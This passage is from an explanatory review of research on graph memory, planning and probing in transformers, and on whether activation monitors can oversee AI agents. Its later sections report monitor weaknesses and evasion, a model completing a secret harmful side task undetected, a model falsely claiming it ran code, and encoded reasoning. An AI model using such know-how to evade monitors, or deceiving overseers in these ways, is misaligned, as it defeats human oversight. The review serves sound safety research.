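where Φ(u) and Φ(v) are arbitrary vectors for the two nodes and W stores the links. To choose an arm, the model would have to apply the table once for every link between the goal and the root, and it would face the same hard learning problem as before.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the node vectors themselves had become organised. Nodes on the same arm had similar vectors, so the model could compare them directly with

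Φ(u) · Φ(v).

In the small example, let a be (0.9, 0.1), x be (0.1, 0.9) and the goal z be (0, 1). The dot product of z with x is 0.9 and with a is 0.1, so the path starts with x. The comparison takes one step however long the arms are. They call this geometric memory, in contrast to the associative memory of a table.

The layout is closely related to powers of the adjacency matrix. Multiplying a matrix by itself many times makes its smoothest patterns dominate. These patterns describe the overall shape of the graph, as they did when mixing neighbours produced a grid, and the node vectors approximate them. In effect, training has already done much of the multiplication, so the model no longer has to search when it receives a question. The tables in *ALPINE* did not provide this benefit for combinations missing from training.

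The layout also appeared in models trained only on individual links, so training doesn't need to reward finding paths for it to form. The models also had room for a table. On one tiny graph, a wide model learned a table in two training steps, while the layout took about 100. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors, models could still memorise the links but failed to combine them. The researchers trace the layout in simpler networks to a bias in how those networks learn, but they leave its cause in transformers open.

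### Which graphs acquire a layout

Memorising a graph doesn't always produce a layout. In November 2026, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers on several kinds of graph until they named a valid next node at least 99.9% of the time. They then compared distances between the models' final-layer activations with distances in the graph. With 60 nodes, the rank correlations were:

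| Graph | Trained on single links | Trained on short walks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Random graph, three links per node | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Small-world graph | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A small-world graph is a ring with links between nearby nodes, where some of the links have been moved to random places. Reddy and colleagues argue that a layout appears when nodes have clearly different roles. On a ring, every node has the same role, so the task doesn't favour any one arrangement of the vectors. When they gradually rewired a symmetric ring, the number of symmetries fell from 120 to 1 and the correlation rose.

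Shared neighbours may also contribute. The model uses a node's final activation to predict the nodes that node links to, and nearby nodes in a small-world graph often link to some of the same ones. That alone would make their activations similar. This explanation does not apply to a one-way chain, where no two nodes lead to the same next node. A layout produced by shared neighbours could be read just as simply from the model's predictions, so it would not be emergent in the sense of Li and colleagues.

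The near-zero score for chains does not necessarily contradict the path-star result, even though each arm of a path-star is a chain, because the two studies looked for different things. Choosing the right arm only requires nodes on the same arm to be close together, in any order, whereas Reddy and colleagues compared all the distances. They also measured final activations, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues found their layout in the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Link direction mattered for the large path-star graphs, which the models learned only when training included every link in both directions. Reddy and colleagues used one-way links for their main chains and rings, but their pattern held when they used two-way links throughout.

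### From small networks to language models

The strongest evidence for search comes from the networks of Brinkmann, Saparov and their colleagues, because both groups traced how links in the prompt became information about distant nodes. But both trained their networks only on paths. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms. They also used different tokens for the start and end of each link, which ordinary text doesn't do. The geometric layouts come from equally specialised networks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note mixed results from tests of whether language models can combine stored facts in ordinary language without writing out the steps.

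Studies of larger models offer some hints. Saparov and colleagues cite two reports of shallow search within a single pass through a network, and Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading language models judged connectivity almost perfectly on small graphs. But that accuracy doesn't reveal the method, because a model can also do well on small graphs by counting links. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on path-star graphs, but they studied its answers, not its activations.

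Brinkmann and colleagues' test could be adapted to a current open model. Researchers would write pairs of prompts describing different family trees or road networks in which the same node lies two links before the goal. They would then swap the activations thought to represent that node between the two prompts and ask the model for the next step without letting it write out its reasoning. If the model works backward from the goal, the swap should leave its answer unchanged, but inserting a different node should change it. Invented names would keep the model from relying on links it had learned in training, and varying the distance to the goal would show how far it can search before it starts to guess.

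## Can a model's coming steps be read from its activations?

Small networks that search backward from a goal represent nodes they have not yet output. A language model that moves through a maze or writes a poem could do something similar, and a probe might then reveal its next steps in advance. However, predicting a step from the activations is easy to confuse with showing that the model represents the step or acts on that representation. Suppose an agent stands in the lower left corner of an open grid and the goal is in the upper right. A probe that finds only the goal's location can predict that the agent will soon go up or right. The activations represent a coming step only if they also distinguish the route the model will take from others that are just as good. The model acts on this representation only if changing it changes the moves.

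### A grid decoded from three tokens

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moves through square grids written as text. Each cell was one token that marked a wall, an open cell, the agent or the goal. The model reasoned briefly in writing, chose to go up, down, left or right, and then received the updated grid. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from open rooms to mazes without loops. On average, about 87% of moves lay on a shortest route to the goal.

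Othello-GPT has to work out the board from a list of moves, but here the prompt shows the whole grid. The researchers tested whether information about the grid reaches the tokens just before the reply. They recorded activations at three template tokens, which mark where the prompt ends and the model's turn begins, and at three matching tokens after the reasoning. Their probe took one activation and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what was in that cell. They repeated this for every cell to produce a map of the grid.

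A nonlinear probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly on grids of that size, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But this linear probe could hardly have succeeded, because it adds one term from the activation to another from the coordinates. The area it assigns to each cell type is therefore always a single patch with straight edges and no holes, which cannot fit an outer wall that surrounds the open cells. A separate linear probe for each cell, like those used for Othello, would be a fairer test.

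The probe's score of 75.7% is also low for a map. In a maze without loops whose corridors are one cell wide, labelling the border as wall and everything else as open would score 72% without using any activations. An 11×11 grid has 40 border cells, all of them walls, and such a maze has 49 cells that are not walls. Two of those hold the agent and the goal, which leaves 47 open cells, so this labelling would get 87 of 121 cells right. It would do better in grids with fewer walls. The probe's score is low partly because the researchers trained it on equal numbers of each cell type, which leads it to label too many cells as agent or goal.

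The results for the agent and the goal are more informative. The probe found 72% to 100% of agent cells and 83% to 99% of goal cells, though it also gave these labels to nearby cells. The most probable cell for each was, on average, less than two steps from the correct one, even on 15×15 grids. If goals were spread evenly over such a grid, always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 steps. So the activations contain the rough locations of the agent and the goal. The probe was poor at identifying inner walls.

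After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the grid's layout towards the next move. Later tokens can still attend to the grid in the prompt, so the drop doesn't mean that the model has lost it.

### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

A move can be wrong in the real grid but sensible on an inaccurate map, so the researchers computed the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

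That conclusion depends on how many mistakes would match by chance, and Arghal and colleagues give no baseline. Suppose the only good choice is to move right, so moving up, down or left is a mistake. If moving right is also the only good choice on the decoded map, no mistake can match. If moving up is the only good choice there, a random mistake matches one time in three, and if up and left are equally good, two times in three. The chance rate could therefore range from zero to about two thirds, depending on how often the two maps disagree. In mazes without loops, 37.4% of mistakes matched, which is only slightly more than one in three.

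The other published figures don't settle the question. On 7×7 grids, 91.5% of moves are listed as correct on both maps but only 90.1% as correct on the decoded map, so the percentages can't all describe the same set of moves.

Mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Suppose the goal is straight up but behind a wall, and the model moves up anyway. That move is wrong in the real grid but right on any map that leaves out the wall, and the probe often misses walls. If the probe missed this one, the mistake would match the decoded map even if the model had represented the wall correctly and failed to plan around it. A useful control would be a map with the true positions of the agent and the goal but no inner walls. If the same share of mistakes matched this map as matched the decoded one, the matches would not be evidence that the model had the walls wrong.

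The model's moves also fit the real grid better (about 87% on average) than the decoded one (82.5%). Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real grid, depending on the grid's size. The model evidently uses information that the probe misses. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more moves fit the decoded maps than the real grid. But extra candidates can only increase the number of moves that count as right, so some improvement was inevitable.

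### Ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at the three template tokens. The decoder is a small transformer with ten learned queries, one for each move. Each query attends to the same three activations and outputs a probability for every direction.

The decoder predicts all ten moves at once because a decoder that predicted them one at a time could base each prediction on its earlier ones. After predicting two moves to the right, it might predict a third just because routes often run straight. Its output would then look like a plan even if the activations contained only the first move.

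The score is the share of routes for which the first N moves are all correct. Guessing at random would give 0.25ᴺ. The best decoder, which had two layers, did much better than that with activations from before the reasoning:

| Moves in a row | Decoded before reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% |

The probe correctly predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from activations taken after the reasoning. Compared with activations from before the reasoning, these gave more accurate predictions for sequences of up to four moves but less accurate ones for longer sequences. The researchers infer that reasoning makes the model's choice of next move more definite but weakens its plan for the longer route.

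Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however. Predicting all the moves together stops the decoder from building on its outputs, but every query can still output the same direction. Suppose each move repeats the one before it 65% of the time. A decoder that read only the first move, correctly in 41.5% of cases, and repeated it four times would then score

0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.074,

about the same as the reported 7.3%. The true rate of repetition may be lower. At 65%, repeating the first move would have scored almost 12% after the reasoning, when the decoder in fact scored below 7.3%. So the activations probably do contain more than the first move, but a baseline that goes straight ahead is needed to show how much.

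The decoder might also work out the route on its own from the locations of the agent and the goal. To check this, the researchers varied the decoder's size and found that a four-layer decoder did no better overall than the two-layer one. They argue that a decoder solving the grid should improve with size. But with only 3,000 routes to learn from, a larger decoder could also do worse because of overfitting.

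The word "plan" also calls for caution because the model chose one move per prompt and received a new grid each time, so it may not have decided on the fifth move until it got there. That move may be predictable at the start simply because the model will face nearly the same grid again. Grids with two equally short routes would help to distinguish planning ahead from deciding at each step. In those grids, the positions of the agent and the goal don't determine which route the model will take, so a decoder that predicted its choice would be detecting something closer to a plan.

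### What patching changed

To test whether the model acts on this information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had different best moves. They then patched activations from one grid into the run on the other, at the grid tokens, the cells that differed, or the tokens used for probing.

Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. When both grids required the same move, patching never changed the answer in 144 tests, so it didn't simply break the model.

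The successful patches provide little evidence for a map. Replacing the grid tokens' activations in every layer is almost the same as writing a different grid in the prompt, and replacing those just before the answer can transfer a choice the model has already made. The failures are not strong evidence against a map either, because later layers can recover the original grid from unedited tokens. The study therefore shows that a probe can predict some coming moves and that the activations represent roughly where the agent and the goal are, but it does not show that the model acts on the decoded map or route.

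### Future moves in a chess network

There is better causal evidence from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but they used the network without this search. The network's input is the current position, with one token per square.

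The experiment used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. A simple probe used the network's activations at the starting position to predict where the player's second move would land. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The network itself only has to output the first move.

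The researchers then made a small change to each position that affected the strong network but not the weak one, and patched the activation of one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the later move lands cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the moves or the change had an average effect of 0.55.

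They also traced how this information reaches the first move. One attention head attends from the square where the first move lands to the square where the later move lands. Setting that one attention weight to zero often did more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero. So in this network, a future move is predictable, the activations represent it, and it affects the choice of the present move. These findings apply only to difficult puzzles that the network solved. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along several lines of play, but these varied greatly with the position.

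A future move that affects the output may not determine it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer of the same network into move probabilities. In thousands of puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. In these puzzles, a probe could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the same attention weight also still made the winning move less likely.

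The winning moves in these puzzles were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and the network usually played quieter moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. They steered the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same edit but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Someone who read only the look-ahead would have mispredicted the network's move in every puzzle it originally failed.

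### The rhyme at the end of the line

Researchers can use rhyme to test whether language models look ahead. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second might end in "night", and a good writer would prepare for that rhyme from the start of the second line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained linear probes on the activation at the newline between the lines to predict the final rhyme word, about eight tokens later. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes on the tokens that followed. For comparison, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. Those probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequency.

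A probe can sometimes predict a coming rhyme from the activation at the newline even if the model hasn't planned it. If the first line ends in "fright", the newline can attend to that word, and the probe can learn that "fright" is often followed by "night". Ma and Rui therefore tested whether the newline's activation affects the rhyme, by patching in one from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines then rhymed with the new word. In every other model the effect was close to zero, however well a probe could predict the rhyme. Most of those models did respond when the patch was at "fright", so they probably attend to that word when they generate the rhyme.

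The researchers traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the newline. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is a rough estimate.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found instead that six relatively simple methods, including steering and activation patching, all failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. The same kind of steering could change a factual answer from Paris to Berlin. The only edits that redirected rhymes were to features from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that breaks a model's MLP computations into many sparse features. In the best case, the edit raised the probability of the rhyme word "around" from almost nothing to 48%.

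That edit took effect at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, so it only had to change the next word. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction that the same edit has no effect at the newline, and limited the claim about transcoders to the six alternatives tested. *What's the plan?* (2026) also counts against a general need for transcoders. It reports that adding the average difference between two sets of activations at the last word of the first line shifted rhymes in every model tested. At the newline, this worked only in some models, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. So simple edits can be enough to change a rhyme, and Jacopin's failures may reflect the particular model or prompts.

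If a model has planned a line around its rhyme, changing the rhyme should also change the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes this test on Qwen3 models. Steering the rhyme changed the intermediate words more than random sampling did in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. In Ma and Rui's experiment, the Qwen3 models showed almost no effect at the newline, but the two findings are compatible if the models prepare for the rhyme by attending directly to the rhyme word.

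### Topics and routes not taken

The probes on ordinary text looked for exact words. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) report in *PARASCOPES* that a general topic is easier to read from activations. They recorded activations from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the break between two paragraphs, and trained a linear map from these to a vector that summarises the next paragraph. A separate decoder turned the vector into text.

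They then measured how similar this text was to the paragraph the model actually wrote. It scored 0.55, compared with 0.20 for text written without context and 0.82 when the model wrote the paragraph again from the full context. Text generated from only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, so the activations revealed about as much as those five tokens did.

Plans for a whole answer were much harder to find. The decoder produced outlines from activations at the end of the prompt. Of these outlines, 54% matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real answer. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a complex probe may infer a plan that isn't there, because the prompt makes some continuations likely.

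Activations can also contain a route that the model doesn't take. In *INTERNAL PLANNING IN LANGUAGE MODELS*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths in graphs listed in the prompt. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. The researchers compressed the activations and the paths into short codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

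On short paths, a model trained to predict the next token had 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not choose as about the decoy. On longer paths the ratio was only 1.45. A decoder could therefore recover a correct path from the activations and still mispredict which path the model will take.

How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. In the path-finding models, the amount of information stayed high for later nodes. In models trained on an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens matter most, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. These measurements can be used to compare distances and tasks, but they don't test whether the models use the information.

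### Steps in a proof

A proof is a graph too, with statements as nodes and edges from premises to conclusions. "Fiona is cold" and "cold people are green" both lead to "Fiona is green", which may support further conclusions. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such graphs in language models. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is one in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

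In one study, researchers gave Qwen3-14B a set of facts and rules, followed by one statement from the correct proof. From the activations at that statement, linear probes predicted how deep it was in the proof, how far it was from other statements, and which ones it was directly linked to. All three predictions were best in the middle layers. They were clearly worse when the model saw the statement alone, when the probes used only word counts, and when the probes were trained on shuffled labels.

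These probes could recover the proof's structure before the model had written any reasoning. But the researchers supplied every statement, including the intermediate conclusions, so the probes only had to connect known steps and did not have to identify which ones the model was about to take. The structure also follows from the facts and rules, so finding it in the activations does not necessarily show that the model had planned the proof. The researchers also probed the model's own reasoning, but only at statements it had already written. There, the graph became clearer as the model wrote if the final answer was right, and changed little if it was wrong.

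To test for a causal effect, Zhong and colleagues paused Qwen3-4B after 384 tokens of reasoning and edited its activations so that the probes' readings moved closer to the correct proof. They used 121 problems the model had got wrong and ran each three times. Without the edit, 47 of the 363 new attempts succeeded, compared with 63 with it. Repeating the edit later in the reasoning raised the number to between 71 and 73.

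The questions were true-or-false, so an edit that merely made the model switch answers would have corrected some mistakes, but it would also have spoiled correct answers. On the problems the model had originally answered correctly, the number of successes hardly changed, from 332 of 363 to between 331 and 336. This makes it more likely that the model uses the directions the probes read. However, the main comparison was with no edit rather than with a random edit of the same size. The edit also used the correct proof, so it may have supplied steps the model had not represented on its own.

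## Could a monitor use these readings?

A monitor is a program that checks a model while it works, so that someone can step in before it does harm. Suppose a company has a language model maintain its computers, and the prompt lists which machines connect to which. The list describes a graph, and one node, the payroll server, is off limits. A monitor that reads activations could try to determine whether the model represents the payroll server as off limits, which machine it is trying to reach, and which connections it is about to use. Laboratories already run activation probes on live traffic, but those probes look for harmful requests, which are much easier to detect.

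### From activations to statements

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the most hopeful result on reading how a model represents its situation. Its probes turned activations from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into statements such as "Ann lives in Rome". The input texts were short and gave each of two people a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

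The first step is to find the words. For each country, the researchers averaged the associated activations and subtracted the average over all countries to get a direction. At every token, the probe picks the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or none if all the products fall below a threshold. Similar probes find names, occupations and foods. The monitor now has "Ann", "Bo", "Rome" and "Oslo", but not who lives where.

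The second step pairs them, using the tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found in 2023. The researchers first moved the two people's tags to their midpoint and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small change x to one person's activation and y to the matching country's, with opposite changes to the other pair, and measured the probability of the right answer, F(x, y). The second derivative

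H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

shows which directions for people match which directions for countries. The 50 most important dimensions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap who lived where. The probe then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name that is most similar to it in those dimensions.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also made the model answer wrongly, by starting the prompt with "Always answer the opposite" or by training it to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. They scored the probes by dividing the number of statements in both the true and decoded lists by the number in either. A probe that found every word but paired them at random would score about 0.33.

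| Text | Condition | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English templates | Normal | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English templates | Told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English stories | Normal | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| English stories | Told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | Normal | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories | Told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories | Trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

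Even when the model's answers were wrong, its activations still encoded most of the facts, so a monitor could have flagged the mismatch. In another test, on gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were less biased than the answers but still showed some bias, so the model's internal representations can be distorted too.

The probes got all six statements right much less often than these scores suggest. They did so for 55% of the English stories and 26% of the Spanish ones, and for only 9% after the model had learned to answer wrongly. With three people in the text, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The facts were also in the prompt, where a second model could have read them. The activations add evidence that the model's wrong answers did not come from misreading the text.

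*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that training such probes requires knowing the true state of the world, and that the probes cannot produce statements nobody anticipated. A monitor for the company's computers could report "the model is heading for payroll" only if someone had thought to include payroll. The model may also not store the full state of the world in one place. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B read about changes to the contents of seven boxes, and probes showed that its activation at the final token did not consistently encode what was in all of them.

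### What the laboratories' probes detect

Google DeepMind uses activation probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmful request was a tiny part of the text. The selected probe, which scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3% of these attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. But it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a narrative.

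Anthropic uses probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month of real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate language model, and the system used both scores to decide whether to refuse. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same two-stage design for cyberattacks, with a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic. Probes take little compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the whole system adds only about 1% to the compute used.

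These reports show that reading activations at scale is practical, but none of these probes decodes a map, a goal or a route. A misuse probe only has to correlate with harmful requests on new traffic, while a monitor that reports what the model represents about its situation also needs evidence from interventions.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and that one case in 1,000 is real. Out of 100,000 cases:

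| | Real | Not real |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 |

The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. For half of the alarms to be right, the probe could wrongly flag only about one harmless case in 1,000.

Checking an agent at every step makes false alarms more likely. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a 100-step task has a 99.4% chance of triggering at least one.

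A second check with the same error rates, and mistakes unrelated to those of the first, would raise the share of correct alarms to about 27%, leaving 90 real cases and 250 false ones. In Anthropic's trial, the probe worked as a filter, and only about one in 110 of the exchanges it sent on for a second check were flagged for refusal. This works for harmful requests because a second model can read the conversation and judge it. If a probe indicates that a model has the wrong map, the text may contain nothing for a second model to check.

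### Obstacles to reading a map

The directions that represent a graph's layout change when the words swap places or more examples are added to the prompt, so a probe fitted to one prompt can miss the layout in the next. Probes on Gemini failed in a similar way on long prompts, in a much simpler task. A single probe would solve this problem if it could be fitted once and then read the connections in new graphs, with new names and prompts of any length. A method that found the right directions in each prompt without labels would also solve it.

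A model may have a clear internal map of the graph and not use it. If the model chooses its next connection by copying from the prompt, a monitor that reads the map will flag errors that have no effect and miss those that do. Researchers could find out whether the model uses the map for a given task by editing it and checking whether the model's route changes to match. It is harder to detect when a model uses information that the monitor can't read. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector steered the output even though three different decoding methods had failed to find the answer in the activations. A monitor's failure to find information is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent.

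The timing of a reading also matters, because the grid that researchers decoded from GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate after the model had reasoned in writing. Rereading the prompt tokens' activations doesn't help, because they stay fixed once computed and can't reflect anything the model works out later. To resolve this, researchers would have to decode the grid throughout the reasoning and show that it is still accurate just before each action.

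Much of the best causal evidence comes from small networks trained on a single game or type of graph. Results can fail to carry over even between language models. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* builds on earlier work with a 70-billion-parameter model, in which probes ranked deceptive responses above honest ones at least 96% of the time. A probe for agents told to collude, trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored only 60% to 66%, where 50% is guessing. On scenarios left out of training, it scored between 55% and 60%. The task differed as well as the model, so size may not be the reason. The same set of edits needs to be tested on a current large model doing ordinary work.

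Finally, a model that looks up relations by matching tags may have no layout to read. Propositional probes partly solve this by reading the tags themselves, and would help more if they worked with dozens of machines instead of two people. If the model retrieves an answer only when asked, the monitor could ask it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) discusses adding a description of the monitoring task to the prompt before applying a probe. For the company's agent, that could mean asking a copy of the model which machine the agent is heading for. The answer would show what the model can retrieve when asked, so researchers would still have to check that it matches what the agent does unasked.

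### Activations or written reasoning?

Many models reason in writing before they act, and a monitor can read that reasoning without a probe. The text can reveal a plan that nobody anticipated. Anthropic tested this kind of monitoring by giving Claude Mythos 5.1 an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete in secret. Anthropic reports that the model succeeded undetected about 25% of the time when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, and 16% to 17% of the time when it could. The model needed very little written reasoning to complete the side tasks, so the monitor had little to read.

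A monitor would want to know how a model represents its situation, and activations can reveal this even when the model doesn't write it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude represented the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations.

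The method can also detect upcoming steps. At the end of a line finishing in "grab it", the description for Claude Opus 4.6 included "rabbit" as the next rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then steered the model with activations rebuilt from the edited description. The steering worked about half the time, so the description had captured something that affects the rhyme.

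However, the descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the prompt. False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the prompt. Each description also runs to hundreds of tokens, so applying the method to every token of a long task would take too much compute.

Another risk is that a tool for reading activations gives a monitor no information beyond the text. *Activation oracles* are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that alone. Activations are most useful when the text is missing, misleading or unreadable. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), for example, probes could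 still pick out concepts when a model encoded its reasoning, because the middle layers represented encoded and plain text similarly.

The two sources can also check each other. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one of its game strategies had won "in my runs", but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it". The model had no tool for running code, which confirmed the reading. A monitor will often lack such confirmation, and a mismatch is then a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is hiding something.

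### Tests to pass before relying on a monitor

For the agent that maintains the company's computers, a monitor should pass at least these tests:

1. It predicts forbidden connections better than a monitor that sees only the prompt, the written reasoning and the log of commands. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how to read a coming choice from activations, cautions that clues already in the prompt can produce a good prediction.
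2. It works on networks, machine names, wordings and prompt lengths that its developers did not use in training, without refitting.
3. When two routes to the same machine are equally short, it predicts which one the agent will take.
4. Replacing the decoded map, goal or next step in the activations changes the agent's actions to match, and equally large edits in other directions do not.
5. Its developers report how many false alarms it raises per 1,000 ordinary tasks and how many real cases it misses, with real cases as rare as they are in use.
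6. It raises the alarm before the agent makes the connection, on a live server. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that such servers process pieces of many requests together, so the software has to match each activation to the right request and token.
7. It holds up against people who know how it works and try to evade it. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques did not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.
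8. It passes all of these tests again whenever the developer retrains the model, since training can move or remove the directions that the monitor reads.
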